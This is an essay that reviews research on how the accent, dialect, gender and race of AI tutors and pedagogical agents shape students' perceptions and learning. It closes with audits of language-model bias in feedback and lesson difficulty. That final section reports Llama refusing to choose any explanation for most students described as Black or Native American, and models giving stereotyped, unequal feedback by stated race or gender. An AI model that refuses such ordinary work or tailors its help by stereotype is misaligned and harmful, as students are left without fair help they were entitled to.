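An agent's voice can suggest a gender, a region and an ethnicity, and in a tutor that only speaks, it is almost the only cue to identity. An unfamiliar accent may change what students think of the speaker and also make the lesson harder to follow, because students have to understand the voice, whereas they can ignore a face.

### Gender in a computer's voice

In *Are Machines Gender Neutral?*, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) removed every gender cue except voice, and 40 participants still applied three gender stereotypes to computers. In the tutoring part of the study, a computer taught participants facts in a female or male voice. As social role theory predicts, participants rated the female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers and technology.

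Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, tried a similar task with 85 Californian undergraduates and modern synthetic voices. They found no significant effect of the voice's gender on recall or ratings. But their published coefficients imply that students rated the female voice about 0.2 standard deviations more competent than the male voice on love and relationships, and about 0.4 less competent on computers. This pattern, which Nass also found, has a p-value of 0.11 and could easily be chance, but the experiment does not show that the stereotype has gone.

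Children may respond to voice gender too. In *Children's responses to computer-synthesized speech in educational media* (Lee, Liao and Ryu, 2007), 80 fifth-graders heard a male or female synthetic voice present stereotypically male or female content. They liked and trusted the voice more when its gender matched their own or suited the content, and the researchers report a learning benefit too. The two kinds of match conflict when a girl learns about a stereotypically male topic. With only 80 children, the learning result needs replication.

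*Role of emotional tone and gender of computer-generated voices in multimedia lessons* (Zhao and Mayer, 2023) reports one experiment with women and another with men. Students watched a short lesson on lightning with a computer voice that was male or female, and happy or sad. Women seem to have responded better to the female voices without learning more from them. Experiments with visible agents have often had the same result, and voice may have affected some of those experiments too, including Zhao's chemistry lesson, which used a converted male voice.

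People may also prefer a voice whose manner resembles their own. Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality*, had introverts and extroverts listen to book reviews in an introverted or extroverted synthetic voice. People preferred the voice that matched their personality and thought better of the reviews they heard in it. Students could likewise think an explanation is better because the voice matches their personality, without understanding it any better.

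### Foreign accents and learning

American students learned less from people with Russian, British or Malaysian accents in experiments cited in *The Effects of an Embodied Pedagogical Agent's Synthetic Speech Accent* (Do, Akter and colleagues, 2022). One explanation is that foreign accents take more effort to understand. In another study the paper cites, American students took longer to evaluate statements spoken in a Mandarin accent than similar statements from native English speakers.

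Prejudice is another explanation. Jones and Zellou describe research by Rubin in which some students expected a foreign accent because of a speaker's ethnicity. These students gave lower ratings or misunderstood what they heard, even when the speaker was a native speaker. An agent's face could therefore change how clear its voice seems. For example, some students might find an agent harder to understand because it looks Asian.

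Do and colleagues tested whether the accent of a synthetic voice also affects learning. They randomly assigned 60 American university students, half of them women, to watch a video in which the same female figure explained lightning in either American or Indian English. Microsoft's speech software generated both voices. None of the students had experience with an Indian language.

| Students | Measure | American voice | Indian voice |
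|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Multiple-choice recall (out of 6) | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Men | Multiple-choice recall (out of 6) | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Women | Written explanation (out of 19) | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Men | Written explanation (out of 19) | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Women | Human-likeness (5 to 25) | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| Men | Human-likeness (5 to 25) | 13.9 | 10.9 |

The accent made a difference to recall only for women. Do and colleagues suggest that women relied more on the narration and men more on the pictures. But women who heard the Indian voice explained lightning in writing as well as the others and did no worse on transfer questions. Trouble following the narration should have lowered those scores too. The gap in women's recall is also about 1.5 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a change of accent. The recall result may well be due to chance, since each group had 15 students, there were seven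 outcomes, and the p-value for the interaction was 0.047.

Do and colleagues recommend that developers match an agent's accent to the learner's country. Their experiment cannot support that advice, because all the students were American. The American voice might be clearer, in which case Indian students would also do better with it. An experiment with students from both countries could test this.

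Jones and Zellou also varied accent, using American voices and voices with a Castilian accent, from Spain. Students rated the Spanish-accented tutor about 0.44 standard deviations less competent, and also less knowledgeable and less helpful. They did not recall significantly less of what it taught, but the program displayed every fact as text while the voice read it, so students did not need to understand the accent. The test was also easy, with about 92 per cent of answers correct, which left little room for accent to affect scores. The ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that people apply prejudice about accents to software.

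A foreign accent can also suit the lesson. Do and colleagues cite a study in which an agent with Spanish-accented English increased motivation in a Spanish class, presumably because the accent made the agent seem to know Spanish.

### A faceless partner with three accents

Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, tested accents in groups rather than with students working alone. The participants were 33 teachers at a professional development workshop, so pupils may respond differently. The teachers worked in 11 groups with Phoenix, an AI partner that had no face and spoke through a laptop on the table. An OpenAI model generated what it said.

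Phoenix had a British, Indian or African American accent. The researchers did not tell the language model which accent Phoenix had, so the accent would not affect what the model wrote. Because of an audio fault, two of the four groups meant to hear the African American voice got only text. The researchers treated these groups as a fourth, text-only condition.

Each group discussed favourite fruits, ranked items for surviving an emergency at sea, and then thought of three more items. Afterwards, the teachers drew Phoenix as they imagined it.

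| Voice | Teachers | Drew a human | Drew a machine | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Indian | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| British | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| None | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Teachers who heard the British accent drew sound waves and computers, and one compared Phoenix to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Those who heard the Indian accent mostly imagined a South Asian man, though one drew a Jamaican in beach clothes. Drawings of the African American Phoenix included a woman in a suit with a briefcase and a young gamer in headphones. Two of the teachers who saw only text still assumed Phoenix was white or European.

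Ravi and colleagues suggest that people associate British voices with machines because science fiction and commercial voice assistants often use British voices. That is plausible, but the groups differed in more than accent. One researcher ran all the British groups, another ran all the Indian ones, and groups with different accents sat in separate rooms. If one researcher introduced Phoenix more warmly than another, any resulting difference between the groups would look like an effect of accent. Teachers in the same group also heard each other talk about Phoenix, so their drawings were not independent.

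This objection applies less to the effect of having a voice, because the same researcher ran the African American and text-only groups. Five of the six teachers who heard the voice drew a human, compared with one of the six who only read the words.

The researchers also analysed video of one group for each accent. The group that heard the British accent treated Phoenix as a tool. They consulted it for facts and to break ties, and one teacher asked another, "why are you being so polite to it?" The group that heard the Indian accent came to treat Phoenix as a peer. They hesitated to involve it at first, but after it gave a good reason for keeping the fishing kit, they began asking for its opinion directly.

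The group whose Phoenix spoke with an African American accent never settled on a role for it. They sometimes ignored it and sometimes waited for it to approve their list, as if it were a teacher. When it kept getting their ranking wrong despite several corrections, they laughed at it and called it an "idiot". Since the language model made the mistake, the accent may have had nothing to do with their frustration. To find out, researchers could have Phoenix make the same mistake in every accent and compare how groups react.

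In the survey, the teachers' ratings of Phoenix's proficiency, manners and personality did not differ significantly between conditions. With so few teachers, the survey could have detected only large differences. The study also provides almost no evidence about matching, because 24 of the teachers were white and one was African American.

### Accent, grammar and conversational style

An accent is only the sound of a person's speech. A dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary, and its speakers may share habits of gesture, eye contact and conversation. African American English, also called African American Vernacular English, has its own consistent rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is", as in "he running".

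Phoenix had an African American accent but did not speak the dialect, because the language model did not adapt its words to the voice. The study therefore cannot show whether children learn more from a tutor that speaks the way they do at home. This matters because, according to *Teaching Reading to African American Children*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, differences between the dialect and written English can slow children's progress in reading and writing.

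Cassell, Geraghty and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling Culturally Authentic Style Shifting with Virtual Peers*, studied how children use the dialect before building an agent that speaks it. They recorded 20 African American children in Chicago, aged 8 to 10, and measured how much of the dialect each child used:

dialect density = number of African American English features / number of words

In pairs, the children built a Lego bridge and then acted out a lesson about it, taking turns as teacher and student. The 14 children who changed their speech between the two tasks averaged 35 features in 360 words while building (a density of 0.10) and 17 in 508 words during the lesson (0.03). They also looked at their partner 7 per cent of the time while building, but 32 per cent when playing the teacher.

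Switching between dialects or styles like this is called code-switching. The children's real teachers had described these 14 as able to speak only African American English. An agent that used the dialect at the same rate in every situation would therefore match the children's accent and grammar but not how the children use them.

### Alex, an agent that speaks the child's dialect

Cassell and colleagues used these recordings to create Alex, an on-screen child who speaks African American English while building and mostly mainstream English during the lesson. No speech software could produce the dialect at the time, so an adult who spoke both varieties recorded Alex's lines, and the researchers altered the pitch to make the voice sound like a child's. A hidden operator classified what the real child said, and a statistical model of the recorded conversations suggested replies.

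Six children who spoke African American English tried the system. Their dialect density averaged 0.16 while building with Alex, 0.08 when playing the student and 0.04 when playing the teacher. Cassell and colleagues conclude that Alex seems able to induce code-switching. But the children in the earlier recordings had switched without Alex, so the six may have been responding to the task. Testing a version of Alex that never switched would have shown whether the agent made a difference.

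Finkelstein, Ogan and colleagues (2011), in *Alex*, describe a later version that automatically identified a student's dialect in order to adjust to it.

In 2013, Finkelstein, Cassell and three others ran a better test of whether dialect affects learning, with third-graders who all spoke African American English. Cassell explained the method to The Hechinger Report. The children heard a recording that they believed was from a child on the other side of Pittsburgh who had chosen an avatar. The speaker made some friendly remarks and then did a science task. Some children heard both parts in African American English, some heard both in mainstream English, and the rest heard the friendly remarks in African American English and the science in mainstream English.

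*Investigating the Impact of Designing and Implementing Culturally Aligned Technological Systems* (Finkelstein, 2015) reports that the children in the study reasoned best about science after hearing a recorded example entirely in African American English. Their reasoning was on average two standard deviations better than when they heard the same example in mainstream English. A difference that large would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 98th. It is almost five times the estimated benefit of giving school pupils an educational agent, and the true effect is probably much smaller.

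Part of the gap may come from the measure, because the researchers judged what children said aloud. Cassell says that those who heard only mainstream English spoke in a slow, laboured way. They may have understood the science but found it harder to express. A written test or a practical task could separate understanding from spoken expression. The children also thought they were exchanging messages with a real child, so they might respond differently to a program.

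*Scaffolding Science Achievement in a Culturally Diverse Classroom*, a page from Cassell's laboratory, offers two explanations. Children may find their own dialect easier to process, or they may feel more rapport with someone who speaks it. In the condition that mixed the dialects, children heard the friendly remarks in their own dialect, so if rapport were the whole explanation, they should have done about as well as the children who heard only African American English. Their weaker results suggest that ease of processing matters, although the sudden change to mainstream English may also have reduced the rapport. The laboratory planned to vary the agent's apparent race and dialect separately, which would be a better test.

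In 2015, Finkelstein was also comparing two versions of Alex over six weeks, one that spoke only mainstream English and one that switched between dialects. The study measured children's self-efficacy and science achievement as well as their speech. Testing over a longer period is important because children who hear a tutor every week may get used to its dialect.

Finkelstein describes a German experiment in which adults found an agent more likeable when it spoke non-standard German. They also adjusted their speech to match the agent's.

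### The risk of caricature

An agent that imitates a group can turn into a caricature of it. Cassell (2009), in *Social Practice*, raises this objection to a 2002 study by Moreno and colleagues. Students in the study preferred tutors of their own race and gender but learned most from a white male tutor. The white man and the Black woman looked professional, but Cassell describes the white woman as "ditsy" and the Black man as a "homeboy". In her interview with The Hechinger Report, she recalls a Black tutor with low-slung trousers, gold chains and a backwards baseball cap. Students may have learned less from this tutor because of his costume rather than his race.

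The same can happen with speech. A designer who knows a few famous features of African American English might put one in every sentence. The children in Chicago used about one feature in every ten words while playing and one in thirty during the pretend lesson. A realistic tutor would therefore often use none in a 20-word explanation. A language model told to "sound Black" could easily use far more. A company could check for this by comparing the model's dialect density with that of real speakers doing the same task.

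Even an accurate imitation of African American English can be wrong for a particular child. Of the 24 African American children whom Cassell observed talking to adults and classmates, 22 spoke only African American English, one spoke only mainstream English and one switched between them. Most came from poor neighbourhoods, and Cassell notes that speakers of the dialect vary widely in how much of it they use and when. Giving every Black child a tutor that speaks the dialect would therefore be applying a stereotype.

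Speech software also offers a limited choice of voices. In 2022, Do and colleagues noted that neither Amazon nor Microsoft had an English voice with a Mexican or Chinese accent. A company that used a Castilian voice for Mexican American pupils would be giving them an accent from Spain.

Avoiding dialect also has a drawback. Cassell objects that Black agents usually speak exactly as white agents do, which treats the dominant group's speech as neutral. Her criticism is strongest when a program uses only mainstream English. A single Black tutor who speaks it is realistic, since many Black Americans do. A program with several characters could include Black characters who speak in different ways, so that none of them has to represent the whole group.

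Recording people from the community, as Cassell's group did with Alex, reduces the risk of caricature. It also lets speakers object to a line before children hear it.

### What speakers of the dialect think

Speakers of African American English disagree about whether it belongs in lessons. Most of the reactions come second-hand from Cassell, who is white and favours using it. She told The Hechinger Report that some of her friends had parents who threatened to beat them for speaking the dialect at home, while others had grandmothers who were angry when they came back from school not speaking it. She has found that bias against the dialect is as common among Black teachers as among white ones.

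At first, one Black teacher told Cassell that she would send a child who said "I be walking" to the principal. After long conversations about how people change their speech, she decided that criticising the dialect meant criticising her own culture. She stopped telling pupils to "speak right" and began asking them to use their "school English".

Some schools refused to let Cassell in when she explained her research. Finkelstein reports that the teachers interviewed after the 2013 experiment would be very uncomfortable using such a system, whatever its benefits for learning. She attributes such reluctance partly to a lack of training about dialects and partly to a fear of causing offence and losing one's job. But parents and teachers can understand the dialect well and still worry that employers and examiners will penalise children who use it, and better evidence about learning would not settle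 that disagreement over using such systems.

The children seemed to enjoy Alex. All six in the first trial were highly engaged, and some sang along. This is encouraging, but children of eight or nine may not notice a caricature that would offend their parents.

One way to handle the disagreement is to let students choose how much dialect they hear. Finkelstein describes *Trinbago Adventures*, a program for Caribbean students that offers this choice. A child who finds the dialect patronising can reduce it, and designers do not have to guess how a child speaks from their race.

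## Default faces and attempts at neutral ones

Students who do not choose or design an agent get the system's default look and voice. Developers can start from ready-made characters, and in one widely used library more than 40 per cent of these are white men. To avoid favouring a group, developers can use an androgynous agent, which looks human but not clearly male or female, or they can use a robot, an animal or plain text. But people often imagine a gender or a race when they cannot see one, so removing the cues does not always make an agent neutral.

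### What students get by default

The genders of agents in experiments are a poor guide to the genders of agents in products. The 20 learning experiments that Armando and colleagues tabulate used 31 male agents, 33 female agents and 4 that were neither. The totals are close because most of the researchers built equal numbers of male and female agents to compare them. The review does not cover commercial tutors, whose makers may need only one character and so have to pick a gender for it.

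The agent's job may influence that decision. Armando and colleagues cite Brahnam and Weaver, who observed that female assistants outnumber male ones. On one web page offering virtual agents, four of the five were women, who helped people at airports or served as talking mannequins in fashion and museum exhibits. The fifth was a man, described as a "virtual doctor". Five agents are weak evidence, but they fit the stereotype of women as assistants and men as advisers.

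Amira, an AI reading tutor used in American schools, has a less realistic default. Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a purple-haired avatar with big, round glasses. Purple hair doesn't indicate an ethnic group, but Amira is a woman's name, and a character's voice and skin can also suggest an identity.

The mother interviewed in the article complained about the teaching rather than the avatar. When her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", the program made her repeat and define it, although she already knew what it meant. Her son refused to try the program. Susanna Loeb, who directs a Stanford centre for tutoring research, says the biggest finding about AI tutors is that few pupils take them up. A trial of different default faces should therefore measure whether pupils keep using the tutor as well as what they learn.

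The best-known criticism of defaults concerns voice assistants. In 2019, a UNESCO report by West and colleagues objected to companies giving assistants such as Siri and Alexa female voices by default. According to Armando and colleagues' summary, gender bias in such systems repeats, reinforces and extends stereotypes. In 2021, Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and began asking new users to choose a voice. A tutoring company could do the same, though few boys would then choose a female tutor.

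### Where the characters come from

Modelling a human figure from scratch takes specialist skill and a lot of time, so many researchers use Rocketbox, a free library of 111 adult avatars that Microsoft released in 2020. *VALID* (Do and Gonzalez-Franco, 2023) reports that more than 40 per cent of these avatars are white men, who make up about 30 per cent of the US population. None of the avatars is Native American or Pacific Islander, and none of the Asian ones wears medical clothes. MakeHuman, another popular tool, has only African, Asian and Caucasian options.

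Developers using Rocketbox could easily end up with a white man even if they had no preference for one. If they wanted a female Asian doctor to teach biology, they would have to create her themselves. These gaps in Rocketbox also limit which agents researchers can test.

Do and Gonzalez-Franco made their own free library, VALID, to fill some of these gaps. It has three men and three women from each of seven racial groups. An artist based the characters on averages of several photographs, and volunteers from each group then corrected them. One Asian volunteer said that a nose bridge looked "too European", and a Black volunteer asked for natural hair in place of straighter styles. Each of the 42 characters comes in the same five outfits, which makes 210 avatars. A researcher can therefore change a tutor's race without changing the clothes, which avoids the problem of the Black tutor in gold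 chains whom Cassell criticised.

The researchers then asked 132 people from 33 countries to identify each character's race and gender. People of every background recognised the Asian, Black and white characters, but typically only people of the same group recognised the Native American, Hispanic and Middle Eastern ones. A company that tests a Hispanic tutor on mostly white staff could conclude that her ethnicity is unclear, even though Hispanic pupils would recognise it. She may have less effect on other pupils, who cannot learn from her that Hispanic women teach mathematics if they do not notice that she is Hispanic.

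Zhao et al. tested recognition with silent clips, using realistic agents in one study and cartoon agents in another. Their viewers had more trouble recognizing Asian agents than VALID's viewers did, perhaps because the categories differed. Zhao's viewers had to distinguish Asian from Indian agents, while VALID had a single Asian category, and its four Asian volunteers were all of Chinese or Vietnamese origin.

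Few viewers may recognise a character's ethnicity even when the drawing is good. Hispanic people can have any skin colour, so a realistic set of Hispanic characters should include some whom strangers would not recognise as Hispanic. A library that kept only the faces everyone identified correctly would leave out people who do not look typical of their group.

Viewers in both of Zhao's studies rated white agents and male agents the least likable. A white man, the easiest character to find in Rocketbox, may therefore be an unpopular default. But the viewers saw only brief clips with no teaching, and students in Zhao's later chemistry experiment learned about equally well from all the agents.

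A developer can also generate a face with AI, but one user's experience suggests that these faces may be skewed too. A participant in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, a 2026 study of disabled people's use of generative AI, said that the system mostly drew white men when she left out gender and ethnicity.

Differences in how realistic generated faces look can also create a bias. Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than real ones. According to the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, the researchers blamed training data made up disproportionately of white faces. A developer who used such a generator and picked the most convincing face would tend to pick a white one. Image generators have improved much since 2023, so a company would have to check whether the one it uses still has this bias.

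### The race people imagine for faceless AI

Leaving out the face does not stop people from associating a tutor with a race. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) found that people tend to think of AI as white even when it has no face, voice, name or body. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes two of their studies. In the first, 459 American adults, equally divided among white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, said which racial group they associated with each of six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and a self-driving car. On average, they chose white for 72 per cent of the technologies, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected if they had picked at random from the six groups offered.

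A list of races may push people to name one, so in the second study 465 other Americans answered in their own words. They named a race for 75 per cent of the technologies, and 71 per cent of those answers were "white". Therefore, about 53 per cent of all answers were "white" (0.75 × 0.71), 22 per cent named another race and 25 per cent named no race. The pattern did not depend on the participant's own race. People in Japan and India also tended to associate faceless AI with whiteness, which makes it unlikely that Americans were simply naming their country's largest group.

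These figures probably overstate how often students think about a tutor's race, because even people who replied in their own words had been asked about race. For instance, most of the teachers who worked with the text-only version of Phoenix drew it as a machine.

People may also associate AI with white people without picturing the AI itself as white. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz propose two explanations. One is that Western cultures treat white as the unstated default and link it with intelligence. The other is that people think about who programs AI, who uses it and whose knowledge goes into it. If the second is right, changing a tutor's face would affect the association less than changing who visibly builds the tutor.

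*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, partly by analysing text instead of questioning people. The researchers used word embeddings, built from billions of words of text, which represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. This method avoids the problem of people giving the answers they think they should give. But the results may partly reflect news about who runs AI companies, so they do not show what a pupil pictures when a tutor's message appears.

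The association could affect how people treat a tutor. Dolan reports that it correlated with greater trust in AI's recommendations. In another of the studies, people gave less intellectually demanding work to a system described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to an identical one trained on data from white adults or from unspecified people, so they treated unspecified data more like white data. If a company advertised a tutor as trained on Black and Latino students' work, hoping to reassure their families, some users might expect less of it.

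The gender people imagine may depend on the role. In *Picture a scientist* (2025), 20 people repeatedly chose which of two faces looked more like a scientist, and the researchers averaged the chosen images. Viewers saw the averaged face as white, male and socially inept. *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces* (2024) used the same general method with 645 people in six countries, but asked them to picture a "person". The averaged images looked more like a woman than a man, and a second study with 115 people found the same. Students might therefore picture a faceless physics expert as a man and a faceless study companion as a woman, although none of these studies covered tutors.

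### Androgynous agents

Viewers have often assigned a gender to agents designed not to have one. In an experiment by Niculescu and colleagues, summarised by Armando and colleagues, 48 people judged the gender of an androgynous medical assistant. Those who had already rated male and female assistants tended to see it as their own gender, while those who saw it first tended to see it as the opposite one. If this result is reliable, a pupil could see the same character as male in one program and female in another, depending on which characters the pupil had already met.

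Movement can also give an agent a gender. McDonnell and colleagues showed 41 people a wooden mannequin walking. It looked female with a woman's walk and male with a man's, and even a walk designed to be neutral made it look female. Zibrek and colleagues found the same effect of male and female movements in 20 people. Animating an androgynous tutor with one actor's recorded movements may therefore give it that actor's gender. A recorded voice would probably have an even stronger effect, since people apply gender stereotypes even to a computer that has only a voice.

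Nag and Yalçın had more success with still pictures. In their first experiment, people tended to think the androgynous agents were men. After the researchers changed the drawings, 72 people in the main experiment recognised the agents as androgynous, but only after reading a definition of an androgynous agent, which pupils opening a mathematics program will not have read.

The 72 people also rated the agents for competence, for stereotypically male traits such as ambition, and for stereotypically female traits such as compassion. The androgynous agents tended to score between the male and female ones, and Nag and Yalçın conclude that they could help reduce stereotyping. But scores in between suggest that people applied both stereotypes weakly rather than neither. The male and female agents also had similar scores for competence, so there was little stereotyping to reduce there.

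Silvervarg and colleagues ran the most relevant test, with 83 children aged 12 to 14. The children first taught mathematics to an androgynous agent, then worked with a male or female one. They saw the androgynous agent as neither clearly a boy nor clearly a girl, yet most gave theirs a gender. Girls preferred teaching the androgynous agent to teaching the male or female one. Boys leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. For chatting, girls preferred the androgynous agent to the male one, and boys preferred it to the female one.

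All the children met the androgynous agent first, so they may have preferred it because they had already taught it. Starting half of them with a male or female agent would have separated the effects of appearance and order. Armando and colleagues list results on perception and preference for this experiment, which do not show whether the androgynous agent helped children learn.

Silvervarg and colleagues tentatively suggest that children can see an androgynous agent as having their own gender and so identify with it. Each child would then have a matching agent without the company having to know the child's gender. However, Armando and colleagues point out that nobody knows which gender the children chose or why. They worry that pupils may see an androgynous mathematics expert as male and an androgynous assistant as female, which would leave the stereotypes intact. They also warn that some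 people feel uneasy when they cannot tell whether someone is a man or a woman, and recommend measuring this unease.

Researchers could study these questions by describing the same androgynous character as male to some pupils, female to others and neither to the rest. Since the face, voice and movements would be identical, any difference in ratings or learning would come from the pupils' beliefs about gender.

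An androgynous human agent still has a skin colour, so androgyny doesn't make its race neutral. Research on how people group strangers suggests another approach. In experiments described by Zhao et al., people watched a discussion and then tried to remember who had said what. They confused speakers of the same race more often than speakers of different races, so they must have been sorting them by race. When other visual cues showed the speakers' teams, people sorted much less by race, but still strongly by gender. An agent in the pupil's own school colours might therefore make race less noticeable without hiding it, though nobody seems to have tried this with a tutor.

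### Robots, animals and plain text

People can perceive robots as having a race too. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* describes an experiment using a simulated shooting task that had earlier revealed bias against Black people. Participants responded to a robot designed to look Black as they did to a Black person. The paper also describes a proposal to give robots colours that match no race, such as blue or green, or to make them look less human. The drawback is that designers make robots human-like so that people will treat them as social partners.

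One argument in the same proposal against simply making more robots look Black or Asian is that people would then associate those groups with servants. This danger seems greater for an assistant that takes orders than for a tutor that explains physics and marks answers, though a pupil who can order the tutor about may still see it as a servant.

The choice of colour may not be neutral either. Scientific American reports a March 2026 study by Jiangen He, Wanqi Zhang and Jessica Barfield, in which more than 1,000 Americans chose colours for robots doing different jobs. Their choices followed biases familiar from human workplaces, but the participants gave practical reasons for them. Members of a design team would probably do the same, so comparing the colours they pick for a tutor and for a cleaner would reveal more than asking them to explain their choices.

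Robots may also suit some students better than others. In an experiment by Kim that Armando and colleagues summarise, 141 students answered an agent's questions about a text. Female students understood the text better with a human agent of either gender than with a robot. Male students did better with a male agent than with a female agent or a robot. Li and colleagues found that 20 men learned more about human-computer interaction from an animated robot than from an animated man, but that 20 women learned equally well from either. Girls learned less from Makransky's drone than from a young woman. These experiments are small and their results for men conflict, but a robot tutor would not be neutral in practice if it taught girls less well.

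Designers can avoid human skin colours by using animal characters. Zhao et al. cite one study in which users preferred a cartoon rabbit as a tutor to a realistic human figure, and another in which more human-like characters seemed more credible. A rabbit may therefore work better as a study companion than as an expert whom pupils have to believe.

Animal and object agents can still have a gender or a nationality. A talking parrot needs a voice, and most voices sound male or female. The phone booth offered to German pupils learning English was meant to look British.

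Text-based agents have no face or voice, but they usually have a name. In *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 144 undergraduates prepared debates with two chatbots that behaved differently. The researchers called the chatbots Taylor and Riley and gave them standard human icons so that gender would not affect the results. They acknowledge that the names are not race-neutral, but think they are common enough among different groups not to influence students. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's results suggest that some students would have imagined a white partner anyway.

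This matters less for comparing the two chatbots if students imagined the same race for both. But Taylor always used one style of argument and Riley the other, so if students pictured the two differently, part of the apparent effect of style could be an effect of the name. Swapping the names for half of the students would prevent this.

Leaving out a picture also affects people differently. In an experiment by Mell and colleagues, 381 people answered a chatbot's questions about sensitive information. They saw a photograph of a woman, a picture of a virtual woman or no picture. Women were most willing to allow a credit check when they saw the virtual woman and least willing with no picture, while men were most willing with no picture. Students make a similar decision when they choose whether to admit to a tutor that they are lost, although homework is less sensitive than credit.

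Plain text seems to do little harm to learning, judging by the museum experiment. The greater drawback would be the loss of role models, because a blue robot cannot show a girl that women become engineers. If she already pictures engineers as white men, a faceless engineering tutor gives her no reason to change her mind.

Hiding identity is also unnecessary for some of the people it is meant to protect. Armando and colleagues describe a study by Vilaro and colleagues in which 53 Black women (average age about 61) received health messages from Black female agents. The women liked that the agents were artificial, which gave them a sense of trust and freedom from human bias. A tutor that looked like an ordinary white professor, or one with no appearance at all, might not have reassured them as much.

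Students can still learn from a robot or a page of text about real people, such as the female engineers whom agents described in the role-model experiments. Researchers could test how much a human face adds by presenting the same story about these engineers through a woman, a robot and plain text, then comparing how many girls in each group choose an engineering course.

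## Fairness when a tutoring system knows who the student is

To match students with agents automatically, a company needs to know each student's gender or race. It can ask the student, look in school records, or use software to guess from a name or voice. The same information may then reach the language model that writes the lessons. Researchers have found that these models often teach differently depending on what they are told about the student. A system that uses race to choose an agent could therefore also let race affect how much criticism a student gets.

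### Feedback on identical essays

Comparing the feedback that Black and white students get in ordinary use would reveal little about bias, because the students wrote different essays. Auditors use a paired design instead. A model comments on the same essay twice, and only the description of the writer changes:

difference = score of the feedback with description A − score with description B

The quality of the essay cancels out, so an average difference too large to be chance must come from the description. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the number of criticisms has a standard deviation of 4 from essay to essay, but the difference between two sets of comments on one essay has a standard deviation of 2. Dividing 600 essays between two descriptions would give a standard error of 4 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.33 criticisms. Using both descriptions for every essay would give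 2 / √600 = 0.08.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used this design with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3) commented on each essay as an English teacher. Some prompts described only the task, and others added one sentence, such as "The student is female."

When the prompt described the student as Black, the models gave more praise and more often encouraged the student to write about personal experience. They more often corrected the English of students described as Hispanic, and gave students described as white more advice about evidence and argument. They gave girls more affectionate comments, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"

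To measure these shifts, the researchers found the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description. They calculated what share of all the feedback those words made up, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Description added | Share of typical words without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
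| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |

These increases are partly circular, because Tan and colleagues chose words that were more common in the feedback for a given description, then counted them in the same feedback. Choosing the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half would give a fairer estimate. The circularity probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since each word had to stand out in more than one model and many fit familiar stereotypes. But it casts doubt on the small increase for girls.

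No students read the feedback, so it is also unclear how much the differences would matter to them. Praise may encourage a student to keep writing. But FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds* quotes the head of the National Writing Project, an American non-profit, who worries that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn". The next step would be to have students revise their essays using the different kinds of feedback and then compare the revisions.

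*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) changed gender cues in the essays themselves. Feedback on essays with female cues was more personal and emotional, but also more directive. The models praised the technical skill of supposedly male writers and the enthusiasm of supposedly female ones. A system can therefore treat girls and boys differently even if its database has no gender field.

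These audits may not apply to the newest tutors. Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race, Gender* that the Stanford study did not include the latest models. Tan and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem, because earlier research found similar biases across several generations of models. A company should still repeat the test on the model it uses, which would take little work because the essays already exist.

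### Deciding how hard a lesson should be

A tutor can also treat students unequally by giving some of them easier material. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, asked models to choose an explanation for a student from versions written at three or five difficulty levels. The prompt described the student by a single characteristic, such as "female" or "low-income".

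Differences were largest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race. GPT-4o chose easier news articles for female students than for male ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 tended to go against common stereotypes. A company that switched models could therefore unknowingly reverse which students got easier lessons.

Llama also refused to choose any explanation in more than 90 per cent of cases when the student was described as "black" or "native american", but in fewer than 20 per cent for every other description. The refusals may come from training meant to prevent discrimination, but a Black student is worse off with no explanation than with one that is slightly too easy.

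When the models wrote their own explanations, some of the personalisation was absurd. GPT-4o presented plumbing to a Christian student as a way to look after God's gifts. It explained exchange rates using apples and oranges for a low-income student, but international investments for a high-income student. The models also often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the prompt was in English.

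The prompts made these results more likely. Weissburg and colleagues asked the model for an explanation suited to the student's "experience and prior knowledge", but gave it only the characteristic to judge by. They acknowledge that a real tutor would soon have the student's answers to go on, and compare their experiment to a first meeting. Repeating it with ten of the student's previous answers in the prompt would show whether the bias disappears when the model has better evidence about the student.

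### Conversations with a simulated student

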